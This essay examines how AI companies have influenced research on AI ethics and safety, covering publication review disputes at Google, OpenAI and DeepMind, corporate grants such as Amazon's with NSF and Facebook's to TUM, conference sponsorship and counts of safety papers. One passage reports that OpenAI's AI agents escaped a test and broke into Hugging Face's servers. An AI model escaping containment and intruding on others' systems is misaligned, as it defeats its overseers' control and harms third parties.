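Dean objected that Gebru's paper covered the harms of language models without covering work that might reduce them. Whether this was ordinary quality control or a standard applied only to critics depends on whether Google also sent back papers that praised language models without covering their harms. Google could check this in its records, but outsiders can't.

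In 2020, Google required two weeks for internal review, and Timnit Gebru and her co-authors seem to have submitted their paper too late to meet that rule. By Gebru's account, the paper's critics stayed anonymous and the authors had no real chance to reply before the decision. Reuters could not determine whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" review, so it is unclear how much influence Google's publicists had.

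### Disputes since 2023

Later disputes are relevant to whether Google's conduct in 2020 was a single lapse, but they do not prove what companies did before 2023, when the companies were smaller and had less money at stake.

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, partly because its limits on publishing had "become too much". OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. But he named no paper that OpenAI had blocked, and its review did not stop his teams from publishing on the regulation of advanced AI and on governing the supply of computing power.

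In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the sources said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, summarising the report, said that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely. Delaying a method that competitors could copy is ordinary trade secrecy and does little harm to policymakers.

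Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also relayed the scientists' more worrying claim that the company had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse. DeepMind seems to have applied a different standard to unflattering results. However, it had reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which suggests that looking better than its rivals was not its only concern.

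OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research later in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED had reported that the company was growing more guarded about negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

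OpenAI's chief economist reported to the company's head of global affairs. The economist's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may well be correct, but readers cannot tell whether the team also had results less favorable to the company that it did not publish. The reporting line also matters for the second of the four tests, because it put economists under the executive who argued the company's case in public. Google made a similar change in 2026, when it moved its AI responsibility team into global affairs.

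OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 concerned contact with outsiders more than papers. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. The dismissed researchers were Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who as an intern at OpenAI had co-written its 2020 report on making developers' claims checkable.

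OpenAI said in a post on X that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

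Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he did so, but gave no details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

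Nobody outside OpenAI can judge between these accounts without the policies and the evidence of what each person shared. METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, so publication was not blocked, but the case is relevant because people may now avoid some questions. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help whichever account is correct, since employees who cannot tell what is forbidden will probably avoid more than the company intended.

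Companies were negotiating similar limits with outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another person explained that the details a laboratory most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to show how risky a model is, which makes the problem hard to solve even in good faith.

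A contract can discourage criticism even after someone has left the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) summarised a Washington Post report on clauses that forbid staff at Google DeepMind's London laboratory to disparage the company. Many had signed one as a condition of employment, and dozens joined an internal discussion of what it meant. One employee thought the clause served to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* (Walker, 2026) reported Google's reply that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed its contracts for new hires. Researchers want it to amend the older agreements too.

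## Company grants to universities and conferences

A company that funds university research is more likely to influence the choice of subject than the findings, because its lawyers do not normally read academics' drafts and it cannot dismiss a professor whose paper it dislikes. In programmes announced in 2019, for example, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, jointly funded research on fairness in AI, and Facebook funded an AI ethics institute in Munich.

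### Influence without instructions

A grant programme usually starts with a call for proposals, in which the funder sets out what it will consider. If the funder asks for ways to make hiring software fairer, a computer scientist with a new algorithm can apply easily, but a legal scholar who thinks employers should not use such software at all will struggle to write an eligible proposal. There is no record of a refusal, because nobody has rejected the legal scholar's idea.

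The funder or the experts it appoints then choose among the applicants. Outside reviewers can keep a company's preferences out of this decision. But they judge applications against the call for proposals, so they cannot make up for projects that the call discouraged researchers from proposing.

Grant renewals can gradually change the mix of research a company funds. For example, a company might support 100 research groups, of which 50 develop technical remedies for bias and 50 study whether governments should restrict AI. If it renews 80% of the technical groups and 60% of the others each time the grants run out, about 26 technical groups (50 × 0.8³) and 11 groups studying restrictions (50 × 0.6³) still have grants after three renewals. The technical groups' share has risen from 50% to 70%, although no researcher has changed subject.

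Applicants also guess what a funder will like. Suppose a researcher could propose either a technical project or a study of restrictions, and expects a 30% chance of winning a $500,000 grant for the first but only a 10% chance for the second. The technical proposal has an expected value of $150,000 and the other $50,000, so the researcher submits the technical one. The company might have been happy to fund either, but it never sees the second proposal and cannot correct the guess.

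Foundations influence researchers in the same ways. Open Philanthropy, for example, published a list of the kinds of governance work it preferred. A company's preferences deserve more suspicion because the company sells the technology the researchers study.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon announced that it and NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years to the $20 million programme. The first call offered up to $7.6 million, half of it from Amazon, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. NSF (2019) expected to make six to nine awards in that call, each worth $750,000 to $1.25 million and lasting up to three years.

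Amazon's eventual contribution is harder to establish. In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), NSF official Henry Kautz still described $10 million from each side as an intention. The 13 projects chosen in 2022 were to receive up to $9.5 million, but the amounts listed in Amazon Science's announcement of the awards add up to only $6.26 million. This is probably because the list leaves out Amazon's money, as NSF's own list of awards does, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. If so, Amazon's share of the 2022 round was at most about $3.2 million, or a third.

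Amazon had no part in NSF's selection, so it could not pick sympathetic researchers from among the applicants. Under the 2019 call, the company could not take part in the review, observe it or read the proposals. It received only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and how many fell into each rating category. Kautz confirmed two years later that NSF alone chose the winners.

The call's wording is a better place to look for influence. NSF wrote that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and contribute to systems that people would readily accept and deploy. Each project had to show computational innovation, and NSF expected a computer scientist to lead it. Applicants also had to explain how they would develop, test or use their results in real systems, or NSF would return the proposal without review. A scholar who wanted to ask whether the police should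 use facial recognition at all would have found these conditions hard to meet.

The call did allow for inconvenient results. One suggested topic was proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend. In each of two groups, the software flags 80% of the people who go on to reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

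| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of those who will not reoffend but get flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no software that makes mistakes can equalise all three measures. A court has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, or stop using the software. Research on fairness algorithms can therefore lead to a political question, even when the call for proposals describes the problem as technical.

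Amazon may not have been responsible for the technical emphasis, and NSF might have written much the same call by itself. NSF's computing directorate, which helped to run the programme, funds computational research whether or not a company is involved. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* explained that companies had data, computing power and staff who knew how people used AI in practice. The agency wanted publicly available research that would benefit "all Americans, including American companies".

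Amazon became more involved once NSF had chosen the winners. Each team signed a separate agreement with Amazon that could require reports, phone calls and site visits. A member of every team had to attend two meetings a year, one of them at Amazon in Seattle. Amazon's researchers could advise the teams and take on their students as interns, but only if the academics wanted this, and the call for proposals barred Amazon's researchers from trying to direct the work. Amazon had no right to approve papers, and teams had to publish all their results promptly, although they could delay releasing data and software that described an invention while they filed for a patent.

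Teams had to give both Amazon and NSF a free licence to use any invention that came out of the research, and had to release their code under permissive open-source licences. The terms ruled out the GNU General Public License, which requires a company that distributes software built on code under that licence to share its own code as well. Amazon, like any other company, could therefore build the results into a product and keep the rest of the product's code secret.

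By 2022 the programme had supported 34 projects. Five from the last round give an idea of the range:

| University | Listed amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $500,000 | Testing whether speech recognition works for people with regional or foreign accents or severe disabilities |
| Michigan State | $331,698 | Removing information that could lead to discrimination from face recognition systems |
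| Columbia | $392,993 | Preventing discrimination in online advertising, pricing and marketing |
| Harvard | $560,345 | Using welfare economics to define fairness, with an application to refugee resettlement |
| Bowling Green State | $392,993 | Explaining risk scores to young offenders and court staff, and checking the scores for bias |

The programme paid for research on harms that Amazon's own products could cause, since the company sold speech and face recognition and online pricing was central to its business. Researchers had already found that Rekognition, Amazon's face analysis software, was worse than competing products at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon disputed their methods. One of the projects that NSF (2021) announced would organise members of the public to look for bias in AI systems. People could use this method on Amazon's products without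 the company's permission.

Most of the teams planned to improve AI systems or explain them better. The Bowling Green researchers worried that families who do not understand a risk score may be less willing to accept the help or supervision the court recommends. Their concern was reasonable, but they assumed that courts would keep using the scores. None of the 24 projects announced in 2021 and 2022 was about catastrophic risk.

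Academics disagreed about the programme from the start. Bill Howe of the University of Washington told the Seattle Times that both the money and Amazon's participation were "really quite huge" for a neglected subject. His colleague Nicholas Weber thought Amazon was taking advantage of NSF's respected peer review system. He also pointed out that researchers who avoid company money on principle might not apply, even though this was a public programme designed for their field. NSF's reviewers could not correct for this, because they could choose only among people willing to take Amazon's money.

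Weber suggested to VentureBeat that Amazon should simply give the money to NSF. This would have removed the separate agreements and made it easier for the company's critics to apply. An NSF spokesman replied that the agency had designed the partnership to protect the researchers' independence and had checked that it gave Amazon no competitive advantage.

It is uncertain how much of the research would have happened without the partnership between NSF and Amazon. Kautz said NSF had been funding work on fairness in AI for some time, so it might have spent its half on similar projects anyway. Amazon's half is more likely to have paid for extra research, particularly as the government was then proposing to cut more than $1 billion from NSF's budget of nearly $8.1 billion. The partnership may also have committed up to $10 million of public money to a subject that suited a company, although many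 people with no stake in Amazon thought the subject needed more research.

### Facebook's gift to Munich

Facebook funded a university directly rather than through a public agency. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced that Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, had confirmed in January 2019 that the company would give it 6.5 million euros for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Quiñonero Candela (2019), who ran applied machine learning at Facebook, gave the sum as $7.5 million over five years in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He listed safety, privacy, fairness and transparency among the issues the institute would study.

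TUM said the support came "without further specifications". The institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, said in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that he had written assurances that he could spend the money on any research he liked. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He planned to hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts instead of creating permanent professorships, so that the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook and win another grant.

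The last safeguard protects the university more than the researchers. TUM would have no permanent salaries to pay when the money ran out, but researchers on short contracts soon need new jobs, and some of those jobs are at technology companies. Facebook had also called the grant "initial", so the institute could hope for more funding.

Quiñonero Candela described a closer relationship, writing that Facebook looked forward to offering an industry perspective on research proposals, which would make them "more actionable and impactful". Researchers can ignore such advice, and it may help them understand how a large platform works. But researchers are still deciding what to study when they write a proposal, so the funder's comments could affect their choice of topic even if Facebook never saw a draft paper.

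Outsiders could not check the terms. In July 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the wording of TUM's contract with Facebook. The science ministry replied that Facebook could have no influence of any kind, but admitted that it did not have the text of the contract (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It based its assurance on what TUM had told it.

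Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University, later wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the contract required TUM to get Facebook's written approval before appointing a different director. Such a clause would not let Facebook choose individual studies, and a donor might want it only to keep the person it had agreed to support in charge. But directors decide much of what an institute studies, so a veto over a replacement is a form of influence and is hard to reconcile with the ministry's reply.

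Critics thought Facebook had bought a better reputation. It was then facing accusations that its news feed was addictive and had helped spread genocidal propaganda in Myanmar. Köver (2019) called the gift successful marketing in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*. Lütge saw nothing wrong with a company improving its image if the research also made algorithms fairer and safer. He acknowledged that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to avoid regulation, but said Facebook had made clear it was willing to accept government oversight. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, thought it legitimate for industry to pay for ethics research, as long as nobody treated the payment as absolution.

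The institute opened in October 2019. Its first projects ranged from AI in self-driving cars to questions of regulation, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019). Self-driving cars had little to do with the complaints against Facebook, but this may not mean that the institute was avoiding its donor. Lütge had already served on the German government's ethics commission on automated driving and could easily have chosen the subject himself.

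### How many academics had company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how widely companies funded AI ethics research. They named the study after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. They searched the websites and CVs of every tenure-track research professor in computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

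The study used two measures. "Direct funding" means that a professor had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. "Any tie" also includes company money for the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral training and any past work for a company, even as an intern or consultant.

| | All computer science | AI | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 267 | 135 | 49 |
| Direct funding, where known | 77 of 149 (52%) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
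| Any tie, where known | 125 of 148 (84%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla and Abdalla argued that companies can influence academics without planning to manipulate them. In their account, professors must bring in research money, so they will be tempted to adapt their work to a funder's idea of ethics, and long exposure to a company's way of thinking may affect them without their noticing. Abdalla and Abdalla did not accuse the companies of a plan to manipulate academics, which they said they could not prove, and they did not question the integrity of individual researchers.

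The figures show that ties to large technology companies were very common at these universities, but they are much weaker evidence that the ties affected anyone's research.

Funding was unknown for 16 of the 49 ethics professors because their websites gave too little information. The true share with company grants could therefore be anywhere from 39% (19 of 49, if none of the 16 had received them) to 71% (35 of 49, if all had). Abdalla and Abdalla's statement that a majority of AI ethics faculty looked to these companies for money is plausible but unproven, even for the four universities. The share with any tie to the companies is more certain, because it would be at least 65% even if none of the 16 had one.

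Companies had funded AI professors in general at the same rate, 58%. This suggests that they were paying for AI research broadly and that ethicists received money because they worked in AI departments. The wider measure gives 97% for the ethics group and 88% for AI professors in general, a difference of about three people in a group of 33.

Neither measure accounts for how much money a professor received or how recently. A summer internship 15 years ago counts the same as a large grant that funds a whole laboratory today. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google, and part of his funding came from the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry. He had a tie by his own measure, yet he wrote one of the harshest criticisms of company funding.

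The published tables also contain a mistake. In the table of AI professors with any tie, the rows for the four universities add up to 103 people, but the totals add up to 135. The Stanford and Berkeley rows are identical to those in the table for ethics professors, so someone probably copied them by accident. The table on direct funding also lists 135 AI professors, which suggests that the overall figures are right and only those two rows are wrong.

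The main limitation is that Abdalla and Abdalla did not examine what the professors wrote. They put anyone with even one paper on any social effect of AI in the ethics group, so their figures do not separate research on biased court software from research on catastrophic risk. They also did not compare professors' topics before and after a first company grant, or with the topics of similar colleagues who had no company grant.

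The pair also looked at commentary in *Nature* and *Science*, which reaches policymakers more readily than technical papers do. They searched for pieces published after 2015 that combined machine learning with words such as "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", and found 17 by academics or industry researchers about AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17, or 59%, had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies.

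A paper needs only one author with a company link to count toward that share. If 30% of potential authors had a link and each paper had three authors, the chance of at least one link would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The high share would therefore be unsurprising even if most people writing about AI and society had never taken company money. Abdalla and Abdalla did not report whether the ten pieces with a link were more favorable to industry than the other seven.

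### Conference sponsors

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and organisers decide which subjects get a workshop or a speaker. Every year since 2015, at least two of the 14 companies had paid for top-level sponsorship of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference in the study, and in some recent years more than five had. Facebook was the only sponsor of one workshop on responsible AI. Only one workshop on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had no organiser with a past or present link to the companies. That workshop dealt with AI in finance and featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

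FAccT, an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is a more revealing case because it exists to examine technology's effects on society. Google sponsored its first three meetings, from 2018 to 2020, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two of them. The organisers published a statement on sponsorship, but Abdalla and Abdalla doubted that disclosure prevents unconscious bias. They preferred to end or severely restrict financial ties between companies and the people who study them.

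Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examined the same conference in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They drew on medicine and public health, where people have long worried about companies paying for evaluations of their own products. "Corporate capture" here means an institution gradually comes to serve the companies it is supposed to examine.

Sponsorship did not keep damaging research out of FAccT. The 2018 facial recognition study that Gebru co-wrote, which tested software from Microsoft and IBM, appeared at the first meeting, and "Stochastic Parrots" appeared at the March 2021 meeting. That same month, after Google had dismissed both Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the organisers suspended Google's sponsorship. They could evidently do without one of their most regular sponsors, at least for a year. It is harder to tell whether sponsorship affected which papers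 people considered submitting.

### Evidence from tobacco and health research

The best evidence that funders can redirect a field comes from industries whose internal documents became public. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how American tobacco companies responded to reports linking smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with people who protected public health, and set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986, the council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

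Much of this research was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as basic research on cancer. Lawyers usually decided which proposals to fund, and they rejected those that accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for studies that might link lung cancer to other causes, including keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, the tobacco industry showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. The public learned the purpose of the funding only after lawsuits forced companies to hand over their files.

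A wider review, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018), supports the same point about topics. It covers 36 studies in health-related fields. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tended to favour work on products and activities it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed companies promoting topics that supported their legal and political positions. In the other ten, researchers described their experience, and most knew that sponsorship could affect priorities.

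A funder of AI research can change what the field knows without falsifying results, so sound individual papers do not prove that company money had no effect. Peer review is a poor defence against this influence because reviewers cannot assess papers that were never written. Technology companies have also used lists of research as evidence of good conduct, as Google did with its papers on responsible AI.

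The comparison with tobacco is weaker when it comes to what the companies funded. The tobacco council steered money away from the harm its products caused, whereas Amazon helped pay for research on bias, a harm its critics had already found in its software. Any parallel would lie in the kind of question researchers asked about the harm. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that companies and many computer scientists treat fairness as a mathematical problem, which leaves out the option of not using a system. But computer scientists favor mathematical problems regardless of who funds them, so this pattern alone does not show that funders influenced the research.

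The evidence about motives is much thinner for AI than for tobacco. No lawsuit has produced files in which a technology company explains how it chose its academic grants. The leaked instruction to strike a "positive tone" was for Google's own staff, and it would be a guess to assume it applied to professors. Abdalla and Abdalla treat the Partnership on AI as a counterpart of the tobacco council, but nobody has shown that lawyers chose its projects. Tobacco companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer while denying it in public. The harms of AI are more varied and harder to measure, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

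The tobacco history gives even less reason to think that company grants drew academics away from catastrophic risk. Tobacco companies avoided research that threatened sales of their main product. A technology company that copied them would have had more reason to discourage work on present harms than work on catastrophic risk, but Amazon and Facebook chose to fund work on present harms.

### Refusing the money

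Some academics decided they could not take company money and remain credible. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google in March 2021 to protest its treatment of Gebru and Mitchell. An established professor can make this choice more easily than a doctoral student whose supervisor depends on the grant. If only critics refuse, the remaining recipients will be friendlier to industry than the field as a whole, even if the money changes nobody's mind.

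Abdalla and Abdalla suggested changes that do not depend on individual sacrifice. They proposed that every researcher publish a complete record of past and present funding, which would have filled the gaps in their own data. They also said universities should state when they will accept company money, and might direct it to departments or national funding bodies instead of individuals. Finally, they suggested separating AI ethics from computer science departments, so that technical researchers could keep working with companies while ethicists stayed financially independent.

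Independent funding would not give academics access to the systems they want to study. Companies treat much of their software and data as trade secrets, and a researcher who needs to examine them may have to accept an internship, a partnership or a grant. The team that tested Rekognition avoided this by submitting photographs and recording the results, as any customer could. Such tests can show that a system makes more mistakes with some faces than others, but not what data the company used or what it already knew about the problem. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore wanted laws that would force companies to open their systems to independent researchers.

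## What company researchers and academics studied

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed count of publications, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment, meaning training models to behave as people intend, and on testing before release. Their attention to bias had fallen. These findings point away from the idea that company money steered researchers toward responsible deployment. If it had, people at AI companies should have written more than university researchers about bias, privacy and misuse, and less about the dangers of very powerful systems.

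The count tests the steering claim less directly than its title suggests, because most of what it calls governance research is technical.

### How the count worked

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including blog posts. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably undercounted its output. In total, they collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

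They then looked for safety and reliability research. A search for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "governance" cut the collection roughly in half. A language model judged the remaining papers and rejected about two-thirds of them, which left 1,178. Using the titles and abstracts, a language model also put each paper into one of eight categories:

- alignment
- testing and evaluation
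- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- the safety of AI agents
- policy and governance
- risks after deployment

Each paper could go into only one category. A study that tests a hiring chatbot for racial bias could reasonably count as testing or as ethics, and consistently choosing one would make the other look neglected. The paper describing this classification names three different OpenAI models as the sorter in different places, which makes the procedure harder to repeat, although the team published its code.

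Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and two at Stanford, each institution gets half a paper and half of the citations. Shares belonging to authors outside the sampled institutions are dropped, which is why the 1,178 papers shrink to 693 after the adjustment. Lead authors get no extra credit. The 2020 report on checking developers' claims had an OpenAI employee as its first author, but OpenAI would get only about a sixth of a paper for it, because ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

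### Results

After this adjustment, the main figures are:

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 (16.7%) | 438 (12.2%) |
| Papers on high-risk uses | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |
| Average citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

Strauss and colleagues put the safety share at 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Another of their tables lists 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers under "all generative AI", but that row evidently leaves out the safety papers, since adding the 255 from companies and 438 from universities gives exactly the totals above. Calculating the shares from that row alone would give 20% and 14%.

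Companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their published work to safety than universities did. Their output on alignment and testing grew markedly over the period, but policy, governance and risks after deployment remained low priorities throughout. Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so the company average mostly reflects Google's work.

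Company papers were also cited more often, making up 30% of the papers but receiving 60% of the citations. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. The citation totals are unreliable, however. The database had no figure for an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had been cited about 13,000 times. OpenAI's recorded total for all its work was only 17,709.

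The figures for high-risk uses come from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The search covered medicine, finance, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, misinformation, copyright, factual accuracy, disclosure, and behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. The gap between the companies' 4% and the academics' 6% is small in absolute terms. If the five companies had matched the academics' share, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67, or 26 more in over five years.

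The gap also varies by subject. Misinformation was the topic of 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of academic ones. Accuracy, which includes the tendency of chatbots to invent facts, was the topic of 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of academic ones. Companies have a commercial reason to study this deployment problem, because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product.

The keywords were crude. The medical search included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" but not "doctor", and the financial search matched any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract. Only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so most were probably about using AI in finance rather than about its risks. The list did not include bias or privacy. The 4% and 6% figures are therefore weak evidence about responsible deployment as a whole.

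The team's publicity overstated the findings. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) stated that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs dealt only with concerns that arise before release. But that percentage was calculated from everything the companies published on generative AI, so the 96% includes papers that had nothing to do with safety, such as ways to make a model faster. The project wants companies to give outsiders data on how their deployed systems behave, and a large gap in deployment research helps its case.

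### Alignment, profit and existential risk

In this sample, the academics were the ones who kept working on bias. That is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the steering claim, under which companies would have studied bias and fairness and academics would have studied more distant dangers.

A company that favours alignment over bias is not necessarily studying catastrophic risk. The alignment category included work on making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as work on models that deceive people or seek power. It would therefore cover both a method for getting a chatbot to follow instructions, which improves a product the company already sells, and a method for stopping a powerful system from misleading its overseers. The testing category is similarly ambiguous because it included both ordinary performance measurements and checks for dangerous abilities.

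Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to both commercial motives and ideas about existential risk. In their account, companies prefer research that makes their products more usable, and have little reason to publicise harms that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. They also trace alignment and testing to a school of thought that treats the model itself as the source of danger and gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. They think these ideas spread through company laboratories and then into universities, partly through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The 2026 journal version of their paper keeps both explanations.

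If Strauss and colleagues are right about the second cause, concern about catastrophe drew attention within the companies away from present harms. This is the ethics camp's "distraction argument", and the opposite of the charge that company money distracted people from catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues argue for their explanation but do not test it. They used regression to study which papers became highly cited, not why researchers chose their subjects.

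A narrower count helps somewhat in telling the two motives apart. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on building systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Of these, 31 were on improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness (good performance on unusual inputs) and 9 on tests for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 covered seven other approaches.

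The popularity of human feedback fits either motive, because the method serves both safety and sales. The neglected approaches are more informative. Delaney and colleagues picked out three with few or no papers, where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much:

- the safety of many AI systems interacting (no papers)
- small demonstrations of deception and similar behaviour, on which researchers can try out remedies (one paper)
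- systems that are safe by design, for example because of a mathematical proof (two papers)

Researchers who cared only about catastrophe would probably have spread their effort more widely, so this is modest evidence for the commercial explanation. The 19 papers on interpretability are modest evidence against it, since that work does less for sales. Delaney and colleagues also noted that all three companies were founded partly out of a wish to reduce large-scale risks. They left such values out of their analysis because they could not tell what effect these would have on the choice between approaches.

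This count is small enough for a technical error to matter. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a total of 61 papers, but the team later fixed an error in its code that raised the total by almost a third.

### Why the count says little about governance before 2023

Strauss and colleagues covered 63 months, 27 of them after 2022, and published no yearly figures by topic. Their chart of company papers separates 2020–2022 from 2023–2025, but it has no printed values and no matching bars for universities. It supports the claim that company research on alignment and testing grew, but not a precise comparison of companies and academics before 2023.

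The earlier years may have looked quite different. Strauss and colleagues classed OpenAI's reports on GPT-2 and on misuse by customers as work on deployment, and thought the company later turned toward existential risk and profitable applications. A count that ended in December 2022 might therefore have supported the steering claim more, at least for OpenAI.

A second difficulty is that alignment papers are not governance papers. A company could hire 100 engineers to work on alignment and still expect its five policy researchers to write only about fairness and documentation. The total would then show a strong interest in alignment and hide what had happened to governance research. Policy and governance, the category that matters most here, was small. The search terms would also miss many governance papers, because a study of arms races or export controls might not mention language models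 in its abstract.

The count also misses the best-known donor-funded institutes studying the governance of transformative AI, such as GovAI and CSET, because none of the six universities housed them. The academics it includes are mainly computer scientists at large American departments, who had always been less likely to write about catastrophic risk. Adding a few dozen people from those institutes would barely change the total for generative AI, but it could considerably change the academic side of the policy category.

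Strauss and colleagues sorted authors by employer rather than by who funded the work, so a professor with a company grant counts as an academic. Such grants were common at several of these universities, which can hide the effect the study was looking for. For example, without any company money, both groups might have devoted 30% of their safety papers to bias. If the money lowered that share to 10% among company staff and 20% among professors with grants, comparing the two groups would show a gap of 10 points, even though the share among company staff had fallen by 20.

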